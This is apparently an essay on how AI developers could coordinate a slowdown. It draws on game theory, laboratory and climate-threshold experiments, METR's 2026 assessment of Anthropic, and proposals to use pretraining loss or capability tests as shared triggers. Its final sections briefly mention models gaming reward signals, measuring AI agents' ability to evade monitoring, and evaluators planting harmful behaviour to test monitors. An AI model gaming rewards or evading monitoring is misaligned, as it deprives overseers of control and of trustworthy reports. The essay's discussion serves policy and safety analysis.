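It is hard to say which side of the limit real developers are on. Morris and Shin (2007) list this difficulty among the criticisms of their own approach in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, since the argument depends on the relative precision of signals that nobody has identified in real life. Players' own behaviour can also create public evidence, for instance through market prices. The wide range around METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that the public evidence is imprecise, but nobody has converted such figures into a scale of danger or measured how far developers' private estimates differ.

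### Could developers just compare readings?

The simplest way to make private evidence public would be for developers to tell one another what they have found. Morris and Shin study this with two players and find that honest reporting depends on whether each player gains from the other's action regardless of its own. If neither does, the players can report their readings truthfully and act together whenever the average reading justifies it. If both do, even slightly, each wants to persuade the other to act and full honesty breaks down, although partly informative talk may still help.

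Developers are probably in the second position. In the payoff tables, a developer that continues does much better if its rival slows down, so each has a reason to exaggerate the danger it sees and to discount what the other reports. This problem would be smaller for a measurement made by an outside body, or one that rivals can check.

### What players did in the laboratory

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels tested the theory with students in Frankfurt and Barcelona in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004). Their earlier working paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), reports 25 sessions with 345 students.

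Fifteen students took part in each session. In each of 16 rounds, they made ten choices between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action paid 20 points for half the session and 50 for the other half. The risky action paid Y points if enough of the 15 chose it and nothing otherwise, where Y was a random number from 10 to 90. In most sessions, the risky action needed all 15 students to succeed at Y = 20, eight at Y = 50, and only one from Y = 76 upwards. Everyone saw Y in 13 sessions, while in the other 12 each student saw a private number within 10 points of Y.

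About 92% of the students' choice patterns fitted a cut-off, with the safe action below it and the risky one above. These are the average cut-offs in the most common version of the game, among students who had not played before:

| Safe payoff | Lowest Y at which joint risk-taking could pay | Predicted cut-off, private numbers | Observed, private numbers | Observed, common number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
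| 20 | 20 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 37.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 52.6 |

With private numbers, the theory's prediction was almost exactly right when the safe payoff was 20, and too pessimistic by nine points when it was 50. When everyone saw Y, groups quickly settled on a cut-off and kept to it, although the theory allowed both outcomes over a wide range and so left room for erratic behaviour. In 24 of the 26 half-sessions with a common number, a clean division separated the values of Y at which the risky action failed from those at which it succeeded, compared with only 9 of the 24 half-sessions with private numbers.

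Public information also lowered the average cut-off by about four points. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to build a shared signal, but the effect is much smaller than the theoretical gap between private evidence and the best joint outcome. When the students saw a common number, their choices best matched a belief that each of the other players had a two-thirds chance of taking the risk. Heinemann and colleagues caution that they arrived at this figure after seeing the data.

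Experience also affected the cut-offs. Groups that first played with a safe payoff of 50, where success took fewer people, and then moved to 20 had cut-offs about five points lower at 20 than groups that started there. One explanation in the paper is that these groups had learned to trust their ability to coordinate. By analogy, developers might do well to start with a joint step that can succeed with only a few of them. The groups never settled on a cut-off that required more than 12 of the 15 to take the risk.

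Higher stakes seem to make people more cautious. A standard session paid about 20 euros for all its choices. Heinemann's lecture slides, *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*, report two extra sessions in which a single randomly chosen decision in each half paid one euro per point. With a safe payoff of 20, the cut-off was about 56 with private numbers and 47 with a common one, compared with 42 and 38 in the standard sessions. This is weak evidence, because there was only one extra session of each kind, but it suggests that the standard results could be too optimistic for developers, who have far more to lose than the students did.

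### A few developers of unequal size

The model assumes very many developers, while the frontier of AI has only a handful. The result changes little, because the rule about equally likely shares has a version for small numbers. With five equal developers, one at the cut-off considers it equally likely that 1, 2, 3, 4 or all 5 will slow down, counting itself. If two are enough, the slowdown has an 80% chance of holding, and if three are needed, it has a 60% chance. At a cost of 0.7, developers therefore slow down once two are enough, which happens at a danger of 0.6. The cut-off is a little lower than with very many developers because each developer's own decision noticeably changes the share that slows down.

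A more serious problem is the assumption that a slowdown needs fewer participants as danger rises. If any one developer could cause a disaster by continuing, a slowdown might need all five, however dangerous acceleration became. A developer at the cut-off would then put the chance of success at one in five, and should join only if the benefit of a successful slowdown were at least five times what it gave up by joining.

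Even that would not guarantee a slowdown. If a slowdown always needs everyone, no level of danger makes it worthwhile to slow down alone. The reasoning that starts from such a level and extends to lower ones therefore cannot begin. It is then stable for everyone to carry on, however great the danger, and the cut-off is only the lowest danger at which a joint slowdown could happen. So it is important to know whether any evidence would make a developer stop even if its rivals did not.

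Differences in size also complicate the calculation. If developers are weighted by computing power and the largest has 40% of the total, it can veto a slowdown whenever θ is below 0.4, because the others cannot make the slowdown hold without it.

Carlsson and van Damme's result covers two players with unequal payoffs. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner show that a single outcome still emerges in larger groups as the errors in players' private evidence shrink toward zero, but which outcome emerges can depend on fine details of those errors. In Morris and Shin's model of one large currency trader and many small ones, the outcome depends on how accurate the large trader's information is compared with everyone else's. Predicting a cut-off for real developers might therefore require knowing how well the largest developer can measure acceleration compared with its smaller rivals.

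### When a first attempt fails

Developers can also try more than once. Angeletos and colleagues extend the model to many periods, with new private evidence arriving in each. In the developers' version, a failed slowdown can be followed by another attempt, and the game ends when one holds. (Real developers could of course resume at any time, so the model leaves out the risk that a successful slowdown falls apart.)

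In the first period, there is a single cut-off as before. If the cut-off is 0.8 and the slowdown fails, it becomes common knowledge that the danger is below 0.8. Nobody can then believe that the danger is high enough for a slowdown to hold without them. With this upper extreme gone, it is always possible that nobody ever tries again.

Whether a second attempt is possible depends on the first cut-off. As private evidence becomes more accurate, the cut-off for a new attempt moves towards c, which is 0.7 in the example. After a failure at 0.8, the danger could still be between 0.7 and 0.8, so a second attempt becomes possible once private evidence is accurate enough. After a failure at 0.6, everyone knows that the danger is below 0.6, so sufficiently accurate private evidence rules out another attempt. The first cut-off tends to be high when early public evidence was reassuring, so slowdowns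 that fail in those conditions are the most likely to get a second attempt.

The result can be long phases in which no attempt is possible, followed by phases in which one could happen but might not. Even someone who knew the true danger could not predict when an attempt would happen. Public news makes the timing even harder to predict. Angeletos and colleagues show that if a new public signal arrives in every period, there are always several possible outcomes, however imprecise the signal is. Staying within the limit of √(2π) therefore no longer ensures a single outcome once developers can try again.

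In two extensions of the model, a failed slowdown discourages new attempts less. If developers have even a rough idea of how many others slowed down, a large but unsuccessful attempt is evidence of danger, and another can follow immediately. If the danger visibly increases, a big enough increase makes the upper extreme possible again and a new attempt inevitable. AI systems change quickly, so a failed slowdown may be a poor guide to what developers would do a year later with much more capable ones.

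## Telling doubt about the danger from doubt about other developers

A developer that keeps going despite worrying evidence may doubt that the danger is real, or it may doubt that its rivals would slow down too. Economists call the first kind of doubt, here about how fast and how dangerous AI acceleration is, fundamental uncertainty, and the second strategic uncertainty. Research can reduce fundamental uncertainty, while strategic uncertainty calls for assurance about the other developers, such as inspections or binding promises. Outsiders have trouble telling the two apart because a developer with either doubt keeps racing.

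### A developer with both doubts

In this version of the example with developers A and B, A doesn't know which of the two payoff tables applies. A assigns probability p to the higher danger and probability q to B slowing down. For simplicity, q is the same under both tables.

At the higher danger, slowing down instead of continuing gains A 15.5 if B slows down and costs it 20 if B continues. At the lower danger, it costs A 12.5 or 32. On average, A therefore gains

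p × (35.5q − 20) + (1 − p) × (19.5q − 32)

from slowing down. This table gives the result for several values of p and q:

| | q = 40% | q = 70% | q = 90% | q = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 30% | −18.7 | −11.4 | −6.5 | −4.1 |
| p = 60% | −13.2 | −4.4 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| p = 90% | −7.6 | 2.5 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| p = 100% | −5.8 | 4.9 | 12.0 | 15.5 |

In the column for q = 40%, A continues even if it is certain of the higher danger. Better evidence about the danger can't change A's decision whenever q is below about 56%. In the row for p = 30%, A continues even if it is certain that B will slow down, and more assurance about B can't change A's decision whenever p is below about 45%.

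We can also calculate the value to A of a study that settles which table applies. Suppose p is 30% and q is 90%. Without the study, A continues. With it, A has a 30% chance of learning that the danger is higher, slowing down and gaining 12, so the study is worth about 3.6. If q is 40%, the study has no value for A's decision, because A would continue whatever the study found.

That holds for a study that only A reads. If B also reads it, and A knows this, the study may raise both p and q. If p starts at 30% and q at 40%, A keeps racing after a private finding that raises p to 90%, but slows down if the finding is public and also raises q to 70%.

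### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Doubt about the facts can also create doubt about the other parties. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Barrett and Dannenberg showed this with 400 students in Magdeburg, who played a game in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips and another €20 that they couldn't spend. Ten of the chips cost €0.10 each and ten cost €1 each. Each member received €0.05 for every chip the group contributed, but lost €15 if the group contributed fewer than 150. Before choosing how many chips to contribute, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

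An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If everyone paid it, each student went home with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody contributed anything. Ten groups played each of four versions of the game:

| What the students knew | Groups that avoided the loss | Average group contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 150, loss €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Threshold 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
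| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both uncertain | 0 of 10 | 80 |

A computerised spinning wheel picked the uncertain values after the students had made their choices. In the two versions with an uncertain threshold, only four of the 20 groups contributed enough to have any chance of escaping, and the best of them had a 20% chance.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss mattered little because even the smallest possible loss was large enough to make contributing worthwhile. When the other nine each give 15 chips, a student who gives nothing saves €6 but forgoes €0.75 in returns, so contributing a full share is worthwhile if the expected loss is at least €5.25. Doubt about the harm would matter if it lowered the expected loss below that figure, much as A keeps racing in the example when p is below 45%.

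Uncertainty about the threshold turns the game from a coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma. With a known threshold of 150, holding back one chip from a group that has exactly enough costs everyone €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. A student who pays €1 for a chip gets €0.15 in reduced risk and €0.05 in returns, while the group of ten gains €2 in total. The group would therefore do best to contribute all 200 chips, but each member does better by keeping the expensive ones.

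The same sum shows how accurately the group must know the threshold. If it lies in a range R chips wide, an extra chip is worth €15/R + €0.05 to the giver, which is at least €1 only if R is about 15.8 or less. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with five ranges and 100 students for each:

| Threshold | Value to the giver of one more €1 chip | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
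|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 version had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results exactly and probably come from the same groups, so the new evidence is in the three middle rows. In those rows, behaviour changed sharply between ranges of 10 and 20, as the theory predicted. Research that narrowed the range from 100 to 30 would have been a major scientific advance, but it would not have helped any group avoid the loss.

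The students' promises also became less reliable. With the widest range, they pledged slightly more than with a known threshold (15.8 chips each, compared with 14.7) but gave about half as much. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said they had used their proposals and pledges mainly to get others to contribute.

*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) explains how uncertainty about a catastrophe's threshold affects cooperation. If the threshold is known, a country that cuts its emissions slightly too little brings on the whole catastrophe, so the danger itself gives each country a reason to comply. If the threshold is uncertain, the same shortfall raises the expected damage only a little. Even a known threshold secures compliance only if the catastrophe is bad enough. In one of Barrett's examples, 20 countries would collectively want to avoid a catastrophe that costs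 each of them 50, but each has an individual incentive to do its share only if the cost is at least 421.

For AI acceleration, the corresponding threshold might be the pace at which safety research can no longer keep up. Nobody has identified that pace, and METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is moving has a very wide range. According to Climate Central, Barrett thinks countries' incentives would change only if uncertainty about the climate threshold fell to almost nothing, and that this will never happen. If the same holds for AI, more research on the danger may persuade every developer that a slowdown is desirable without giving any of them a reason to take part.

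However, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a later paper on such experiments, reports that groups cooperate more when they know a threshold exists, even if they don't know where, than when there is none. Barrett and Dannenberg's students also chose their contributions only once and could not react to one another. Developers who can watch their rivals and speed up in response have another reason to hold back, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

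To limit greenhouse gases, Barrett suggests attaching consequences that do not depend on where the natural threshold lies. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so each country wanted to join as long as enough others did. Developers could similarly agree on a measurable limit, with a penalty for exceeding it, such as losing access to chips. The limit could be somewhat arbitrary, as long as everyone knew exactly where it was and the penalty was severe.

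### Putting a price on doubt about others

In the example, q was a number in A's head. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2009), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, found a way to estimate such beliefs from people's choices by comparing a gamble on what other people will do with a gamble on a die.

According to the 2004 working-paper version, students in groups of four, seven or ten chose between a safe amount, which rose from €1.50 to €15 in ten steps, and a risky option that paid €15 or nothing. In one set of choices, the risky option was a lottery with a two-thirds chance of winning. In three other sets, it paid out if a third, two-thirds or all of the other group members also chose it. The students got no feedback between their 40 choices, and the experimenters paid them for only one.

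The highest safe amount that a student turns down shows what the risky option is worth to them. Suppose a student gives up €7.50 for the lottery but only €6 for the game. Both offer €15, so the student presumably thinks the others are less than two-thirds likely to cooperate. The lottery is needed because a cautious person would put a low price on the game even with complete trust in the others. In all three places where the experiment ran, students who avoided the lottery also tended to avoid the games.

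Frankfurt students in groups of ten valued the lottery at about €7.50 on average. They valued the game at €9.40 when four members had to join for the group to succeed, €6.50 when seven had to, and €4 when all ten had to. Heinemann and colleagues used the observed choices to calculate how often randomly formed groups would succeed. With a safe alternative of €7.50, a Frankfurt group of ten would almost always succeed if it needed four members, but only 4% of the time if it needed seven. If it needed all ten, it would succeed only 2% of the time, even with a safe alternative of €1.50.

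The students also misjudged one another. Most underestimated the chance of success when only a third of the others had to join, and overestimated it when two-thirds or all had to. Accurate information about the others would therefore encourage people to join in the first case and discourage them in the other two. If a slowdown needs every developer to join, an honest survey of their intentions could make the slowdown less likely.

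In *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*, Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022), including Heinemann, point out a weakness of the method. A player might put a low price on the game out of pessimism about what the others will do, but also out of a dislike of unknown odds or of depending on other people at all. The researchers compared bets with known odds, bets with unknown odds and bets on another player's choice, all with the same possible payoffs. In a two-player coordination game, the typical participant had no particular dislike of depending on the other player but was pessimistic about getting the better outcome. This is fairly good news for assurance, since better information can correct pessimism more easily than a dislike of relying on anyone.

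### Do students tell us anything about developers?

Students playing for €15 may be a poor guide to how governments, or companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, would behave. Companies have lawyers and can negotiate for months. They also differ greatly in size and will deal with each other again.

Small stakes are the easiest objection to answer. Multiplying every amount in Barrett and Dannenberg's game by a million would leave the dividing line at 15.8 chips, because it depends only on the ratio of the loss to the cost of a chip. Larger stakes could make players more cautious, but most of these students were already averse to risk, and Barrett and Dannenberg found that their risk aversion had no visible effect on their choices. But Heinemann and colleagues' two high-stakes sessions suggested that coordination is harder than it looks at ordinary laboratory stakes.

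A little evidence also comes from people who aren't students. Heinemann and colleagues included 86 participants at a meeting in Cologne, most of them members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. They were more varied in age and profession than the students, and they too became less willing to take the risk as more of the others had to join. Barrett and Dannenberg add that real climate negotiations look like their uncertain-threshold groups, since countries agreed on a limit of 2°C in 2009 and then pledged too little to meet it. I put little weight on this comparison because countries had many other reasons to pledge too little.

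The objection is much stronger against the success rates. In groups of seven that needed five members to take the risk, with €7.50 as the safe alternative, the calculated chance of success was 13% for students in Frankfurt, 68% for the Cologne group and 83% for students in Barcelona. The Barcelona sample had only 28 people, but if two groups of students can differ this much, we can't assume that any of these percentages holds for five AI companies. The direction of the effects probably does carry over, because the incentives make joint action harder as more parties have to join and as the location of the threshold becomes less certain.

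### Finding out which doubt is holding a developer back

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that he was convinced AI progress had to slow down. He committed Anthropic unilaterally to admitting outside evaluators, but left limits on the pace of progress to coordination among companies and governments. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) likewise pointed to competitive pressure against slowing down alone. Both statements suggest strategic uncertainty, but they also fit a prisoner's dilemma.

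Conditional commitments would tell us more. Someone could give each developer a grid like the one for A, with specific findings about acceleration down the side and the number of rivals that have verifiably slowed down along the top, and ask it to mark where it would slow down too. The pattern of answers matters more than any single one:

- If the answer changes as more rivals slow down but hardly changes with the findings, the developer needs assurance, and further research on the danger will not move it.
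- If it changes with the findings but not with the number of rivals, the developer needs evidence.
- If it changes only when the findings are alarming and most rivals have slowed down, the developer needs both. A public measurement might then supply some of each.
- If the developer would carry on in every box, neither evidence nor assurance will be enough.

The grid should name findings that someone could observe. A promise to slow down "if acceleration becomes dangerous" has the same flaw as the pledges to meet an unknown threshold, which most students broke. Legal risk may also make companies hesitate to fill in the grid. Lawfare warns that a US court could treat a coordinated pause as an illegal restriction of output, and that the risk depends on how much commitment the scheme requires.

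Developers' actions are harder to fake than their promises. If a developer delays a training run soon after new evidence of danger appears, while its rivals carry on, it was probably waiting for evidence. If it ignores the evidence but delays after a rival does, it was more likely waiting for others to slow down. A single delay proves little, since models also run late for ordinary technical reasons.

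## Choosing measurements of AI acceleration that everyone can check

A developer can promise to slow down at a particular finding only if its rivals can tell when someone has made that finding. This rules out a lot of evidence that is perfectly good for other purposes. To start a joint slowdown, a measurement needs five properties:

- All developers can see it, and know that the others see it too. Otherwise it remains private evidence for whoever holds it.
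- It is comparable across developers. If A and B both report a twofold speed-up but calculate it from different tests, neither knows whether the other has reached the agreed point.
- It is hard to game. A developer can gain when its rivals slow down and it does not, so it has a reason to understate its own progress.
- It is timely. In the worked example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, joint pacing could fail once rivals took more than about eight months to notice a change.
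- Developers have agreed beforehand which level calls for action. Barrett and Dannenberg's students mostly avoided the loss when they knew the threshold, and never did when it could lie anywhere in a wide range. Developers that choose the level after seeing the results will also each favour one that they have not yet reached.

All five are hard to achieve at once because the most informative evidence comes from unreleased models and internal experiments, which developers have commercial reasons to hide.

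### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two or three full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. It took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. Lorica adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

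The doubling METR reported is relative to Anthropic's pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The published evidence for AI acceleration comes mostly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only statistical error under one method, and estimates across methods range from 1.1 to 2.9.

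METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Outsiders could not have reached the estimate of 1.9 themselves, because recent unreleased models raised it from the roughly 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the released models alone show a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, and otherwise a steady pace.

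METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is even harder to check because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of it to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thinks other factors played a part in late 2025. If we simply take 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have brought the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

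Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Even full publication might not have settled the matter, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

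Rivals also have to decide how independent METR was. One member of its team discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also says that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. It deserves credit for disclosing both facts, and the risk of losing access would affect any evaluator that depends on a developer's permission.

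A rival deciding whether to slow down can therefore read the assessment's conclusion but not the private evidence behind it, so it cannot repeat the analysis. It can only trust METR or compare the conclusion with its own records. The assessment also covers only one developer, and it took 11 weeks. In that time, a company moving at twice its old pace would make as much progress as it used to make in about 22 weeks.

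### Twice as fast at what?

Everyone could accept METR's figure and still disagree about how much AI is speeding things up. Cotra shows that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to researchers.

Overall progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms, which use that compute more efficiently. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. For example, if the two had contributed equally before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra settles on two to three times as fast.

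Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally. With the same compute, doubling the rate of discovery then takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten. Anthropic staff informally put it at about 12.

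So one person could say that AI has made Anthropic twice as fast and another that it has made it ten times as fast, and both could be right. An agreement that takes effect "when AI doubles the speed of research" could therefore lead to a serious dispute. To avoid this, the agreement would have to name the quantity, the tests and the earlier period used as the baseline. The choice of baseline alone could change the answer, and METR lists an unusually slow earlier period among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

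### What Anthropic said in August

Anthropic's wording three months earlier shows how private evidence can fail to reach the public. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic also said Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company added to its production software.

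METR read a private version for its companion review. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

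The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, since 1.97 is below 2. But the public wording suggested that Anthropic was below 2, while the private estimate allowed that it might be above. This difference matters because Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration also uses the figure 2.

A measurement with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a rule with a cut-off at two has to specify how to treat error. If the central estimate has to reach two, METR's 1.9 falls just short. If the whole interval has to lie above two, the central estimate would have to reach about 2.5, assuming the interval keeps its present proportions. At an estimate of 2.2, honest developers could disagree about whether the rule applied unless they had agreed beforehand which test to use.

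Anthropic had earlier relied on softer evidence. Its February Risk Report drew partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because it had a small sample, coarse questions and a framing that could affect the answers. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence.

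### OpenAI's proposal to use pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to set shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Every developer already calculates this number.

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a huge collection. In later training, it learns to solve problems and follow instructions, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts unfamiliar text after pretraining alone.

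Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate a model's loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". We do this for every token (a word or piece of a word), take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. This average is the loss, also called log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better prediction. If the model gave every correct token a probability of 40%, its loss would be −ln(0.4), or about 0.92.

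OpenAI measures its loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The last column of this table converts the published figures, as overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists them, into the constant probability that would give the same loss:

| Point on OpenAI's scale | Loss | Equivalent probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
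| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Loss has two advantages as a signal. Developers can calculate it as soon as pretraining ends, long before they release the model. It also reflects both better algorithms and more computing power, so it captures efficiency gains that a limit on computing power alone would miss.

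Pretraining loss can also reveal a change of pace. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the new one, so a monitor that reported once a year could miss the whole change.

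That sevenfold increase does not mean OpenAI's overall progress is seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. In those years OpenAI improved its models mainly after pretraining. The measure misses this progress, so it makes the earlier period look slower than it was and the later speed-up look larger. Some of the change could also be an artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

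### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Each company measures loss on its own code. One company's code may be easier to predict than another's, so a loss of 0.80 at OpenAI and 0.80 at Anthropic need not mean the same thing. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan accepts that the slopes of the curves can be compared. Comparing slopes would be enough to see whether several developers are speeding up at once, but a common cap requires comparable loss levels.

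Models also divide text into tokens differently, so a lower average loss per token doesn't always mean better prediction. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, and another splits it into 200 with an average loss of 1.05. The first model's total loss is 225 and the second's is 210, so the second predicted the passage better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would correct for this. An outside body could also test every developer's models on the same fresh text, which it would have to keep secret so that nobody could train on it.

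A common test would still miss what models learn after pretraining. Kaplan compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because of what OpenAI did after pretraining. GPT-4.5 scores 12 points lower than o3, even though its loss is lower by more than a year of progress at OpenAI's pre-2026 rate. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. These comparisons are strong evidence that loss is not a complete measure of capability, though they don't show that it is useless as a warning.

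Developers can also game loss. Kaplan says that they can change the measured loss by altering the training recipe or the format of the test. For instance, a developer near a limit could leave some code out of pretraining and train the model on it later. The measured loss on code would be higher, but the finished model might be just as capable. Developers had little reason to do this when loss was only an internal research tool, but a binding limit would give them one.

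Finally, a cap on loss could push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). The concern is plausible because a model that learns from rewards may find ways to earn them that its developer did not intend, though it is unclear how much the danger would grow.

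Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough idea of how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress, using models that anyone can download and test. Ivanov found that among reasoning models with equal perplexity, capability still rose over time at 52% of the usual pace (interval 35% to 75%). If this held for the leading developers, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. It might achieve less, because the developers in Ivanov's data were free to improve pretraining, while those under a cap would move their effort elsewhere. Halving the pace would still be a substantial slowdown, so this result weakens Pachocki's proposal less than it may seem to.

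### Measuring more than one thing

Kaplan instead proposes combining measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and other developers.

Overall capability is the easiest of these to compare, because an outside body can give every model the same tests. But tests become less precise as models outgrow them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes METR's measure of how long a software task a model can complete about half the time. By March 2026, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had too few tasks hard enough for the model. An agreement therefore needs a procedure for replacing tests while keeping the same capability threshold. Developers can also train their models towards the tests,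 or withhold their best models from testing.

Measuring AI's effect on research comes closest to measuring AI acceleration directly, but that effect is hard to define. AI can write most of a company's code while people still make the important decisions. This seems roughly true at Anthropic, where METR found that AI working entirely on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Staff can report how much faster they feel with AI, but METR's review of the February survey shows that such answers may prove little. Timed experiments, in which researchers do comparable tasks with and without AI, would be more convincing but slower and more expensive.

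Oversight of AI agents affects how dangerous AI progress is more than how fast it is. The same rate of progress is riskier if agents do most of a company's research and can avoid its monitoring. Evaluators could plant harmful behaviour in test runs and count how much of it the monitors catch. The results would be useful for Pachocki's proposal, which lets developers cross a limit only once they can monitor their models well enough. But a developer could improve its score by planting behaviour that is easy to catch, so someone else should choose the tests.

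Another possible measure is how much of a developer's computing power goes to making models more capable and how much goes to safety. METR intended to check this at Anthropic, but the company dropped that part midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. Even with full records, people could disagree about how to categorize the work, because an experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety work, capability work or both.

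Of these options, a common set of capability tests that includes unreleased models seems the best starting point for a shared trigger. Evaluators embedded in each company could run the tests, and loss on shared hidden text could serve as an early warning, since it is available before the later training begins. In the table, "if published" means that the measure depends on figures that developers currently control:

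| Measurement | Visible to all | Comparable | Hard to game | Timely | Agreed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Conclusions, but not most key evidence | No, one developer only | Fairly, though Anthropic controlled access | 11 weeks of work | Only Anthropic's own threshold |
| Capability tests, released models | Yes | Yes, with the same tests | Partly | No, misses internal models | No |
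| Capability tests, all models | If published | Yes, with the same tests | Partly, and more so with outside testers | Yes | No |
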